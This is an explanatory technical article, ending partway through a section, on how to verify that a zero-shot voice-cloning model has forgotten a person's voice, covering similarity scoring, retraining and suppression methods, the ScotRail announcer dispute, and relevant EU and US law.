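# Verifying That a Speech Model Has Forgotten a Specific Person's Voice

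## How speech models hold and reproduce a voice

Text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken audio, long offered only a few voices per product, each recorded for that purpose. The leading systems can now imitate almost anyone from a few seconds of audio, and some people who believe a company has used their voice this way want it removed. Researchers have responded with methods that alter a trained model so that it no longer reproduces, or no longer recognises, a chosen person's voice. Checking whether such a method has worked requires some knowledge of where these systems store a voice and of the scores engineers use to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

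### From a short prompt to a cloned voice

Earlier neural systems such as Tacotron 2 and VITS typically spoke only in the voices of a fixed set of registered speakers (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hearing the Whispers*). Adding a voice meant collecting recordings of that person and training on them. Zero-shot text-to-speech does not need this step. The user supplies the text and a voice prompt, a short recording of the voice to imitate, and the model speaks the text in that voice even if its training data includes no recordings of that person.

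*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a Microsoft model that set the pattern for later ones. VALL-E relies on a neural codec, a separate network that compresses audio into whole numbers and can expand them back into sound. The codec produces eight numbers 75 times a second, each an index into a table of 1,024 entries, so ten seconds of speech become a grid of 750 by 8. A language model can predict these numbers much as it predicts text. To clone a voice from a three-second recording, VALL-E takes the phonemes (units of pronunciation) of the recording and of the new text, followed by the recording's numbers, and continues the sequence. It predicts the first number in each group of eight, which matters most to the sound, one time step after another, and a companion network fills in the other seven. The codec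 then turns the grid into a waveform.

The training explains why this works for speakers the model has never heard. The training data has no labeled prompts, so any opening stretch of a recording serves as the prompt for what follows. A recording of someone reading aloud usually has one speaker throughout, so the model must continue in the same voice to predict the rest well. Wang and colleagues trained their model on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 speakers, and it learned a general ability to continue a voice. They tested it only on speakers absent from the training data.

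Meta's Voicebox gains the same ability by learning to fill gaps in speech. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) hid stretches of recorded speech and trained a network to restore them from the surrounding audio and the full transcript. The network learns $p(x_{mis} \mid y, x_{ctx})$, the distribution of the missing audio $x_{mis}$ given the text $y$ and the surrounding audio $x_{ctx}$. The training used no speaker labels. Cloning a voice is a special case of this task, in which the prompt is the first part of an utterance and the network generates the missing second part.

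Newer systems mix these designs. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) describes CosyVoice2 as a language model that turns text into speech tokens, a second network that turns the tokens into a spectrogram (a chart of the sound's energy by frequency over time), and a third that turns the spectrogram into a waveform. The language model and the spectrogram network both receive the reference recording, so someone trying to block a voice has to consider both routes. Training datasets have also grown. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained that model on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. It still needs only about three seconds of recorded speech to reproduce a new voice.

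### Where a person can persist

A person's voice can remain in the training recordings, in the model's weights, or in voice profiles and prompts that a service stores outside the model. Removing it from one does not remove it from the others.

The recordings are the simplest case because they are files, which a company can delete or stop adding to. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, says on its help page that it uses certain customer data to improve its models, largely exempts enterprise customers by default, and lets anyone opt out in the account settings. Opting out limits what the company may do with recordings, but does not by itself alter a model that has already learned from them.

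The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a trained model runs on them without using the training recordings again. If a developer fine-tunes a model on one speaker, meaning that the developer trains it further on that person's recordings, the model can produce that voice on demand. The Qwen team did this to give Qwen3-TTS specific voices. Cai and colleagues found that fine-tuning also leaves traces from which an outsider can infer who was in the data. If a speaker instead contributed only a few minutes to a huge general corpus, their recordings changed the weights slightly, along with everyone else's, and the model's ability to imitate them may depend very little on that change.

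Profiles and prompts are stored outside the model. Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice either from a recording with its transcript or from a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a similar component, a speaker encoder that needs only one clip and no transcript. A service that saves the clip or the embedding can recreate the voice later with an unmodified model. Deleting the saved item does not change the model, so anyone else with a recording of the person can still use it to clone the voice. If the developer has released the weights openly, as the Qwen team has, this can happen on computers the developer does not control.

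Models that recognise speech represent people differently from models that generate it. A speech recogniser outputs text, so it can't reproduce a voice, though a speaker's recordings may still have shaped its weights. A speaker-identification model picks a name from a fixed list, so each person corresponds to a label. Forgetting then has a fairly definite target, since accuracy on that person's recordings should fall to chance. *Speech Unlearning* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) studies such models on a dataset of 1,211 speakers, where chance is under 0.1%. A zero-shot cloning model has no labels for people. It has a general ability to imitate voices, and the prompt supplies the voice to imitate.

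### Scoring whether two recordings share a speaker

Most evidence about a cloned voice comes from a speaker verifier, a separate model that scores how likely two recordings are to come from the same person. The verifier turns each recording into an embedding, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

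This measure, called speaker similarity (SIM), ranges from −1 to 1. A higher value means the verifier places the two voices closer together.

The number means little without a reference point from real speech. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, the first work on unlearning speakers in zero-shot text-to-speech. They scored random pairs of genuine recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, using a verifier built on the speech model WavLM.

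| Pairs of real recordings (100 of each) | Lower quartile | Mean | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Different speakers | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

So two recordings of one person score well below 1 on this scale, and a cloned voice at 0.65 is about as close to its target as the target's own recordings are to each other. These baselines also vary between studies. Le and colleagues used a WavLM verifier and reported 0.754 for real speech from the same collection, nearly a tenth higher, probably because they selected and paired their clips differently.

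Changing the verifier shifts the scale much more. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.944, 0.866 and 0.766 for one system's cloned speech on three verifiers. The highest score also comes from a WavLM-based verifier, yet it is far above the typical scores in the table, so knowing that a verifier is based on WavLM is not enough to identify its scale. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) lists 77.2 (that is, 0.772) as the best English similarity among current cloning systems. That figure ranks those systems against one another and is not comparable with a score from a different verifier.

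Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that the embeddings verifiers commonly use capture mainly timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. A low SIM is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting if the person paces their sentences distinctively.

A verifier needs a threshold to turn a similarity score into a decision. The verifier in *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice cloning, returns both the similarity and an accept-or-reject verdict, and the benchmark reports how often cloned speech is accepted. A verifier can make a false match, accepting recordings of two different people as one person, or a missed match, rejecting two recordings of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. For the audiobook pairs above, any threshold between 0.17 and 0.57 would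 misjudge at most about a quarter of either the same-person or the different-person pairs, and one in the middle of that range would probably do much better.

Since a threshold is a choice, researchers often report figures that do not depend on one. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. An EER of 2% means that both error rates are 2% at that threshold, and an EER of 50% means that the verifier does no better than chance. Builders of voice-login systems want a low EER, but someone checking that a voice has disappeared from a model's output wants a high one, so readers moving between the two literatures can easily misread the figure.

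AUC, short for area under the curve, is the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from another. An AUC of 0.5 means the score does not separate the groups, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly. Cai and colleagues compared the scores of speakers whose recordings were used in fine-tuning with those of speakers whose recordings were not, and the AUC stayed above 0.80 across three cloning models. The speaker whose recordings were used therefore scored higher in more than four out of five random pairings.

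### Unlearning and retraining

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training data, or what the model learned from that data, no longer affects it. Cheng and Amiri divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should forget, and a retain set, on which it should work as before. The forget set may be a single recording or everything from one speaker. When it covers a whole person, that person is usually called the forget speaker and the others the retained speakers.

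The direct way to remove a voice from a speech model is to train a new model from scratch without the forget set, the recordings to be deleted. Researchers call this exact unlearning because the deleted recordings cannot have influenced a model that never processed them, and they use the retrained model as a standard for judging other methods. Retraining is expensive, so few developers will repeat a training run on millions of hours of speech at one person's request. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model to try to reach a similar result at a small fraction of the cost. It does not guarantee that the recordings' influence is gone, so the adjusted model has to be tested.

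Kim and colleagues found that a cloning model can reproduce a person's voice about as well after being retrained without that person's recordings. They trained their own version of Voicebox on about 50,000 hours of speech from some 7,000 people, then picked ten of those people to forget. When they prompted the original model with these speakers' voices, its output scored an average SIM of 0.708 against the prompts. After they retrained the model from scratch without the ten, which is exact unlearning, the score was 0.687. The ten had contributed only about twenty minutes each, a little over three hours in total, and the model could still learn how to continue a voice from thousands of other people. Removing a person's influence and preventing the model from producing their voice are therefore separate goals, and a request to be forgotten may mean either.

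### A request to remove a voice

In 2025 ScotRail, the Scottish train operator, used a synthetic announcer named Iona on some of its services. The voiceover artist Gayanne Potter said that the Swedish company ReadSpeaker had trained Iona on recordings she had made for a different purpose. *'Stop using my voice'* (BBC News) reported that she wanted the voice removed from the trains. *Actress says ScotRail's new AI announcer uses her voice data without permission* (STV News) reported that she had asked ReadSpeaker to stop using her data and offered to repay her fee if the company deleted the data. She says the company refused. ReadSpeaker said it had a contract to use her voice and had already dealt with her concerns. ScotRail at first had no plans to drop Iona, but in August *Scotrail to replace controversial AI announcer* (Villegas, 2025) reported that it would.

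Replacing the announcer takes Iona off the trains but doesn't by itself change ReadSpeaker's models or archives. Suppose the company had accepted Potter's offer and sent her a truthful receipt confirming that it had deleted her recordings. If she is right about the training, the model behind Iona would still have spoken in the same voice, because it generates speech from its weights and doesn't need the recordings. A second receipt confirming that the model had been deleted would not have shown whether other models had learned from the same recordings or whether a customer held a copy. Any passenger who had recorded three seconds of an announcement would also have had enough audio for a voice prompt.

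## Deciding what has to be shown

When a company says its model has forgotten someone's voice, it may mean that it deleted the recordings, that the recordings no longer affect the model, or that the model no longer speaks in that voice. Gayanne Potter wanted more than one of these. She asked ReadSpeaker to stop using her data, and she wanted the voice taken off the trains. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, and a model can pass a test for one while failing a test for another. Anyone checking therefore needs to know which claim the company is making before testing it.

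### What each claim means

Deletion means that the company no longer holds the person's recordings or any files it made from them, such as transcripts, speaker embeddings and saved voice prompts, whether in training sets, backups or customer accounts. The evidence is an inventory of where the files were, logs of their removal, and confirmation from anyone who received copies. Running the model adds little evidence because the model doesn't use those files.

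Influence removal is a claim about weights. The model should be as it would have been if the person's recordings had never been in the training data. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the training data, $D_f$ for the forget speaker's recordings and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact when

$$U\big(A(D),\,D_f\big)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus D_f)$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Two developers who retrain from scratch on the same data will usually end up with different weights, so nobody can demand that an unlearned model match one particular retrained model number for number. The standard is a retrained model, or ideally several, and the unlearned model should differ from them no more than they differ from one another.

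Methods that approximate retraining sometimes come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. However, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that nearly all of these methods were developed for older kinds of model, such as classifiers, and that they do not carry over easily to generative ones.

Voice suppression concerns what the model outputs. Kim and colleagues define it by two conditions. Given a prompt from a forget speaker, the model should speak the text in some other voice, and given a prompt from a retained speaker, it should clone that voice as before. A natural standard for "some other voice" is that the output should resemble the person's genuine recordings about as much as a different person's speech does, which is a score of roughly 0.02 to 0.17 on their verifier. A developer who reports only that the score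 went down has not shown that the output meets this standard.

This definition covers only prompts taken from the person concerned. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, add a stricter condition for cases where several people ask to be forgotten: speech prompted by one of them should not resemble any of the others. This matters because a person who wants their voice gone has little reason to care whose prompt produced it. They tested the condition with 15 forget speakers from the training data of StyleTTS2, an open cloning model. With the unmodified model, the closest match among the other 14 scored 0.91 on average, above the 0.86 at which their verifier treats two recordings as the same person, and none of their methods lowered that score. Strangers also score high on this verifier, so some of the similarity is probably ordinary resemblance.

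### Why retraining does not suppress a voice

Kim and colleagues' retrained model is the clearest evidence that removing speakers' influence from a model doesn't suppress its ability to clone them, because it still cloned the ten speakers left out of its training. They compared it with a fine-tuned model, which they made by training the original for another 145,000 steps on everyone except the ten. Fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining and relies on the model gradually losing what it is no longer trained on. They also scored the original, retrained and fine-tuned models on speakers from a separate collection who weren't in the training data.

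| Model | SIM, ten forget speakers | SIM, people never in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned without the ten | 0.675 | 0.658 |

Retraining moved the ten speakers' scores only about 3% of the way from their original level to a stranger's 0.09, and fine-tuning moved them about 5%. This is partly because the original model already cloned strangers at 0.649 (right-hand column), so being a stranger to the model offers almost no protection. The ten scored higher than the strangers, but most of that lead remained after retraining (0.059 before, 0.044 after). The lead probably comes mainly from differences between the two sets of recordings, and only slightly from the model having trained on the ten.

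The fine-tuned model also shows why SIM is a poor measure of influence. It scored 0.012 lower than the retrained model, so by SIM it looks more thoroughly unlearned than the standard it is supposed to approximate. But its training started from weights that the ten speakers' recordings had shaped, and the extra steps may not have erased their effect. The gap may also be chance, since Kim and colleagues report results for only one model of each kind.

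Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem in text models. A developer can remove every document containing a certain phone number and retrain, but the new model may still produce the number because it has learned from other examples what phone numbers look like.

The result would be different for a voice that a developer built by fine-tuning on one person's recordings, as Potter says happened with Iona. A model trained without those recordings would have a different default voice. Influence removal would therefore stop the model from producing the person's voice in ordinary use, but a voice prompt could still reproduce it if the underlying model accepts such prompts.

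### Why suppression does not remove influence

Most suppression methods do not attempt to remove influence. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a method that steers the model's internal activity while it generates speech. The method doesn't change the weights, so whatever the recordings contributed to them is still there. Kim and colleagues' method, teacher-guided unlearning, does change the weights, and it lowers the ten speakers' SIM to 0.169, within the range for strangers. But it does so by training the model on those speakers' recordings a second time, drawing them about a fifth of the time.

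In a zero-shot model, complete suppression conflicts with exact influence removal. A model free of the ten speakers' influence would still clone them well, as it does other strangers. A model that refuses to clone these ten people but clones everyone else can't be equivalent to one that never had their data. So a developer who claims to have achieved both goals with the same weights is wrong about at least one. Someone with a recording of a person could also try it as a prompt and, if the model clones other voices but not this one, guess that the person had asked to be removed.

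A developer can still pursue both goals by retraining the model without the recordings and then putting a filter around it that blocks the voice. The claim of influence removal then covers the model, and the claim of suppression covers the whole service. To block the voice, the service has to keep some way of recognising the person.

### Hard cases

Lee and colleagues expect most real opt-out requests to come from people whose recordings were never in the training data. The original model was already trained without these people, so there is no influence to remove, and a certificate of removal would be no use to them. Suppression is still meaningful for them. Kim and colleagues' original model cloned one such speaker at 0.678, and teacher-guided unlearning reduced this to 0.186. This result contradicts Lee and colleagues' statement that the method cannot handle people outside the training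 set. However, the developer has to obtain the person's recordings and train on them, which gives the person an influence on the model that they did not have before.

Lee and colleagues' method avoids that training but suppresses voices less. For ten people outside the training data, it lowered SIM from 0.668 to 0.488. They used a different verifier and do not report how two strangers score on it, so the result is hard to interpret. But another method in their tests reached 0.106 on the same verifier, which suggests that 0.488 is well short of the standard.

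Success with speakers outside the training data may not carry over to speakers in it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the forget speakers' scores separated from everyone else's. With a single forget speaker, their best result was 0.99 for someone outside the training data and 0.95 for someone in it. With 15 forget speakers, the figures were 0.81 and 0.77. These are small gaps from one model, and the single-speaker comparison rests on one person in each group. Still, a developer handling a request from someone in the training data should test on that person rather than on an outsider.

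If a retained speaker sounds like the forget speaker, it is unclear what "this voice" refers to. Kim and colleagues selected retained speakers' recordings that scored above 0.40 in similarity to a forget speaker's, which is higher than strangers usually score. The original model cloned these retained voices with a similarity of 0.637, and teacher-guided unlearning barely changed that, at 0.622. Three other unlearning methods lowered it to between 0.316 and 0.411. Suppression can therefore be selective, at least for voices this similar.

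But most pairs of recordings from one person still score above 0.40. With an identical twin or a skilled impressionist, the definition of suppression may become impossible to satisfy, because the model would have to refuse one voice and clone another that the verifier can't tell apart from it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict others who sound similar. But if the model still clones those people, anyone could use their recordings to get close to the forgotten voice. A checker can't determine by measurement whose interest should come first, but can at least ask the developer to state how similar a retained voice may be before the model blocks it, and to report results for voices on both sides of that threshold.

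Some systems must recognise a person in order to refuse to imitate them. Lee and colleagues' method, for example, keeps a pool of speaker embeddings for everyone who has opted out. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the general point with Spider-Man. A filter that blocks pictures of him has to be able to identify him, so a developer who removes him from the model may still need another part of the system to recognise him. For a voice, the company therefore creates and keeps a new record of the person because they asked to be forgotten.

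The record also has to be good enough to distinguish the person from other speakers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter that compared each prompt with recordings of the forget speaker and substituted another voice if the similarity to any recording exceeded 0.86. With one forget speaker from the training data, the filter lowered that person's similarity from 0.88 to 0.63, but it also lowered the retained speakers' average from 0.87 to 0.63, apparently because it replaced their voices too. When the researchers supplied the correct identities, the retained speakers stayed at 0.87. A company that relies on a filter should therefore claim that its service suppresses the voice, not that the voice has been deleted. It should also say what it keeps about the person, who can read it, and whether it uses the record for anything besides blocking.

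### What the law asks for

In the European Union the main provision is Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten". A person can require a company to erase their personal data on certain grounds, for instance if they have withdrawn the consent the company relied on, if they have successfully objected to the processing, or if the processing was unlawful. Recordings of an identifiable person are personal data, so Article 17 clearly covers deleting them. Bogen and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often assume it also applies to trained models, but that this question is still open. They think reading it to require erasing a whole model at one person's request would probably be too broad, and add that such a request may have nothing to do with what the model can output.

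The GDPR applies to ReadSpeaker because it is a Swedish company, but Potter might have no ground for erasure if the contract ReadSpeaker cites did cover the training.

The GDPR can apply to the weights themselves if they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation, explains when a model counts as anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Operating an anonymous model falls outside the GDPR unless new personal data comes in. To qualify, a model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that personal data about anyone in the training data could be extracted or obtained through queries, allowing for every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer must be able to back up the claim, and passing tests against known attacks, such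 as membership inference (working out whether someone's data was in the training set), is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The opinion's example of a model that cannot be anonymous is a generative model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice, which is close to what Potter alleges.

The opinion is harder to apply to zero-shot models. Under the opinion, authorities should check that a model's output does not relate to the people whose data trained it. On a literal reading, Kim and colleagues' original model fails for the ten speakers, because a prompt from any of them produces their voice. The retrained model behaves almost identically but passes for those ten, because their data did not train it. A developer could reasonably reply that the voice comes from the prompt, not the weights, and the opinion does not cover this case. On either reading, anonymity is closest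 to influence removal but is a weaker requirement, because a model could differ measurably from a retrained one and still reveal nothing about anyone.

The EDPB treats suppression mainly as a way of reducing harm. It lists output filters, and techniques applied after training to remove or suppress personal data, among the measures that may support a company's reliance on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis. It adds that measures aimed at output may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting the data. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the data concerned. If that is impossible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the company could retrain the model instead.

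These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. In mid-November, an article listed on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the changes as planned.

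In *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb objects to a proposed article that it says would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, while offering little more than a reference to the existing right to object. If noyb is right, people would find it harder to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful, and would have to rely more on the right to object.

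The GDPR protects a voice more strongly when a company uses it to identify someone. It defines biometric data as the product of technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An ordinary recording does not meet that definition by itself, but a speaker embedding in a register of blocked voices very likely does, because the register exists to recognise people. A company that suppresses voices this way will probably need the person's explicit consent, which someone who wants no trace kept may refuse. According to The Brussels Times article *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council's position would permit some use of sensitive data for biometric verification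 and for developing and running AI systems, with added safeguards.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 17. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has instead pursued individual companies. In 2021 it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that the company had developed with users' photos. Deleting a model removes the data's influence without the company having to show that the model has unlearned anything. In a 2023 case over Amazon's Alexa assistant, a court order required Amazon to delete certain voice recordings and barred it from improving its products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete. Neither order would stop a different company's model from imitating the person.

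Voice-likeness laws come closest to requiring suppression. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, gives people a claim against unauthorised use of their voice, including simulations of it. Liability does not depend on the training data, so a company that had deleted a singer's recordings, or retrained its model without them, could still be liable for a convincing clone. The act also covers anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice without permission. A model fine-tuned on one singer fits that description much better than a general cloning model.

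The act's test is whether the sound is readily identifiable as a particular person, and it sets no similarity score. A low SIM would therefore help a company's defence but would not be conclusive. Common verifiers give little weight to rhythm, so a singer's fans might recognise a voice from its phrasing even when the verifier scores it as a stranger's.

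## Finding out how the voice was removed

When Kim and colleagues tried several ways of suppressing ten people's voices in one cloning model, two methods produced almost the same SIM scores (0.169 and 0.179). The first left the model speaking clearly in some other voice, but with the second, a speech recogniser got nearly half the words wrong. SIM alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes or show whether the voice would return if someone switched off a filter. An auditor therefore needs to know what the developer did before deciding what to test.

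A developer can remove a voice by retraining the weights, altering the model's internal activity while it generates speech, or replacing the voice prompt before it reaches the model. An auditor with access to the model files can narrow down the method by comparing the model from before the removal request with the one now in use. If the weights are identical, the protection is in the software around the model, and anyone who runs the model without that software can generate the voice again. If only some weights differ, their location shows which part of the model the developer retrained. An auditor who can only send prompts to a service has to ask the developer which method was used, and should request records that support the answer. Developers of speech recognisers face the same choice. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) describes retraining a recogniser to scatter a speaker's embeddings,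 while *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a method that acts while the recogniser runs.

### Four ways of retraining one model

Kim and colleagues compared four methods on their version of Voicebox, using about 15 minutes of speech from each forget speaker for unlearning and another five for testing. They measured SIM and word error rate (WER). WER is the number of mistakes a speech recogniser makes in transcribing the output, divided by the number of words in the text. The retained speakers were audiobook readers from outside the training data.

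| Method | Forget SIM | Retained SIM | Forget WER | Retained WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gradient reversal | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Divergence maximisation | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning (SGU) | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

**Gradient reversal** is the simplest. Training normally changes the weights $\theta$ in small steps that reduce a loss $L$, which measures how badly the model reproduces its training recordings. For the forget speakers' recordings $D_f$, the developer takes the steps in the opposite direction:

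$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The model gets worse at reproducing those recordings, but nothing in the procedure restricts the damage to the voice. It can just as easily affect pronunciation or the ability to clone anyone at all. In this test retained SIM fell by 0.212 and forget SIM by 0.306, and the two ended up close together. The method had mostly made a worse cloning model.

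**Divergence maximisation** adds some protection for retained speakers. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $\theta$, and trains a second copy, $\theta^-$, to match it on retained speakers' samples $(x^r, y^r)$ and to differ from it on forget speakers' samples $(x^f, y^f)$, where $x$ is speech and $y$ its text:

$$L_{KL}=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\theta(x^r,y^r)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^r,y^r)\big)-(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\theta(x^f,y^f)\,\|\,\theta^-(x^f,y^f)\big)$$

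KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the balance, here 0.5. Because the loss subtracts this divergence, which has no upper limit, the model can keep lowering its loss by moving further from the original, and the furthest outputs are not speech. Kim and colleagues searched for workable learning rates for both this method and gradient reversal, but report that the gradients still grew out of control.

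The resulting forget SIM is almost within the usual range for strangers, and the WER is 47.2%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to return noise for forget speakers instead of a different voice. In the same paper's noise-removal experiment, covering half of each genuine recording with loud noise lowered SIM from 0.689 to 0.213 and raised WER to 47.9%, though the speaker was the same. A verifier can give a low score because the voice is unclear, so an auditor should never accept a low SIM without a WER measured on the same clips.

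### Training the model to answer in another voice

SGU and TGU avoid the runaway loss by giving the model a definite target. When the prompt comes from a forget speaker, the target is ordinary speech in a different voice. This target is hard to find because Voicebox learns from speech aligned with its text frame by frame, and nobody has recordings of random speakers reading the forget speaker's sentences with the same timing.

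SGU gets around this by joining two recordings. The developer places an utterance from a forget speaker next to one from a retained speaker, hides all of the second, and trains the model to fill it in. The model thus learns to follow a forget speaker's voice with someone else's. But Voicebox normally fills a gap using the audio on both sides, and here it has audio on only one side, from a different speaker. Kim and colleagues could not hide a stretch in the middle instead, because the two speakers' tempo and rhythm do not match. They attribute SGU's weaker results to this restriction. The results in the table are consistent with that explanation, since SGU suppressed the forget speakers nearly as well as TGU but reduced retained SIM by 0.126, seven times as much as TGU did.

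TGU uses the original model as a teacher to generate the missing targets. Given text and no voice prompt, Voicebox generates speech in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. So for each sample from a forget speaker, the frozen teacher generates the same text in a random voice, $\bar{x}=\theta(y)$. The developer then trains the copy to produce $\bar{x}$ when given the forget speaker's prompt.

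In symbols, Voicebox starts from noise $x_0$ and moves it towards a spectrogram as time $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity $v_t$, the direction and speed of that movement. During training the developer mixes noise and target, and the correct velocity $u_t$ is the rate at which the mixture changes:

$$w^f=(1-(1-\sigma_{min})t)\,x_0+t\,\bar{x},\qquad u_t=\bar{x}-(1-\sigma_{min})\,x_0$$

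where $\sigma_{min}$ is a small constant. The forgetting loss is the average squared error in the predicted velocity:

$$L_{forget}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert m\odot\big[u_t-v_t(w^f,y,x^f_{ctx};\theta^-)\big]\big\rVert^2$$

$x^f_{ctx}$ is the audible part of the forget speaker's recording, and the mask $m$ limits the comparison to the hidden part. The loss for retained speakers, $L_{remain}$, has the same form, but its target is the speaker's own recording. The full loss is $\lambda L_{remain}+(1-\lambda)L_{forget}$, with $\lambda=0.2$.

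This weighting puts four fifths of the weight on forgetting, but according to the same paper's appendix, forget speakers supplied only about a fifth of the samples. If both settings apply, they cancel out and the two goals count equally. If 0.2 only describes the sampling, retained speakers count four times as much as forget speakers. An auditor should ask for the training code, because a description of the method leaves choices like this one unclear.

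The voice is meant to be random because if the model always altered a forget speaker's voice in the same way, such as by raising its pitch, a user could work out the change and reverse it. Kim and colleagues propose a separate score, spk-ZRF, to measure whether the output voice is random enough.

The results for TGU also hold up in a listening test. Twenty-five people rated how similar each prompt and its output sounded, from 1 to 5. For forget speakers, the average fell from 4.44 with the original model to 1.28 with TGU, while for retained speakers it rose from 4.47 to 4.67. Genuine recordings of the same people scored only 3.70 to 3.89 against the prompts, probably because the instructions also asked listeners to consider speaking style and background noise. The ratings therefore measure more than identity, but a drop of more than three points is hard to explain without a change in the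 voice itself.

The settings used to generate speech also matter. Voicebox exaggerates the influence of the prompt and text by an adjustable amount $\alpha$, which Kim and colleagues fixed at 0.7:

$$\hat{v}_t=(1+\alpha)\,v_t(w,x_{ctx},y)-\alpha\,v_t(w)$$

At $\alpha=0$ the TGU model's forget SIM rose from 0.169 to 0.265, above the upper quartile for strangers, although retained SIM fell to 0.552. Anyone running the model locally can set $\alpha$ to any value, so an auditor should test more than the default. When the developer stopped training also matters. Forget SIM and retained SIM both dropped within the first tenth of training, and retained SIM took the remaining steps to recover. A developer in a hurry could stop early, with the voice suppressed but cloning damaged for everyone.

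TGU doesn't remove the model's ability to generate voices like the forgotten one. It trains the model to respond differently to certain prompts, so the weights must now distinguish the forget speakers from everyone else. The link between prompt and voice can also re-form. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that using TGU to remove a second speaker raised the first speaker's SIM from 0.164 to 0.612. The developer may also still have the teacher, a complete copy of the model from before the request.

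### Retraining only the part that sets the style

In some models, the developer can remove a voice by retraining only one component. StyleTTS2 has an encoder that summarises a recording as a style representation, a diffusion module that generates such a representation for new speech, and a decoder that turns it into sound. Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only the diffusion module. They used a retained speaker's recording as the target and, half the time, replaced only the prompt with one from a forget speaker. The loss is the squared distance between the module's output and the target, $\lVert z_{student}-z_{target}\rVert^2$.

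They tried two sources for the target. In teacher-guided poisoning (TGP), their adaptation of TGU, the original diffusion module generates the target from the retained speaker's recording. In encoder-guided poisoning (EGP), the target comes directly from the style encoder, which avoids the errors of a generated target. "Poisoning" is their word for training a model to fail at one chosen task. Both variants aim at the voice of a real retained speaker, chosen at random, whereas TGU aims at a voice the model has made up.

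To either variant they could add a triplet loss, which pushes the output away from the forget speakers as well as pulling it towards the target:

$$L_{triplet}=\big[\lVert z_{student}-z_{target}\rVert^2-\lVert z_{student}-z_{neg}\rVert^2+\beta\big]_+$$

Here $z_{neg}$ represents a forget speaker, and the bracket counts as zero when its contents are negative. The penalty therefore stops once the output is closer to the target than to the forget speaker by a margin $\beta$ of 0.3. It applies only when the prompt comes from a forget speaker.

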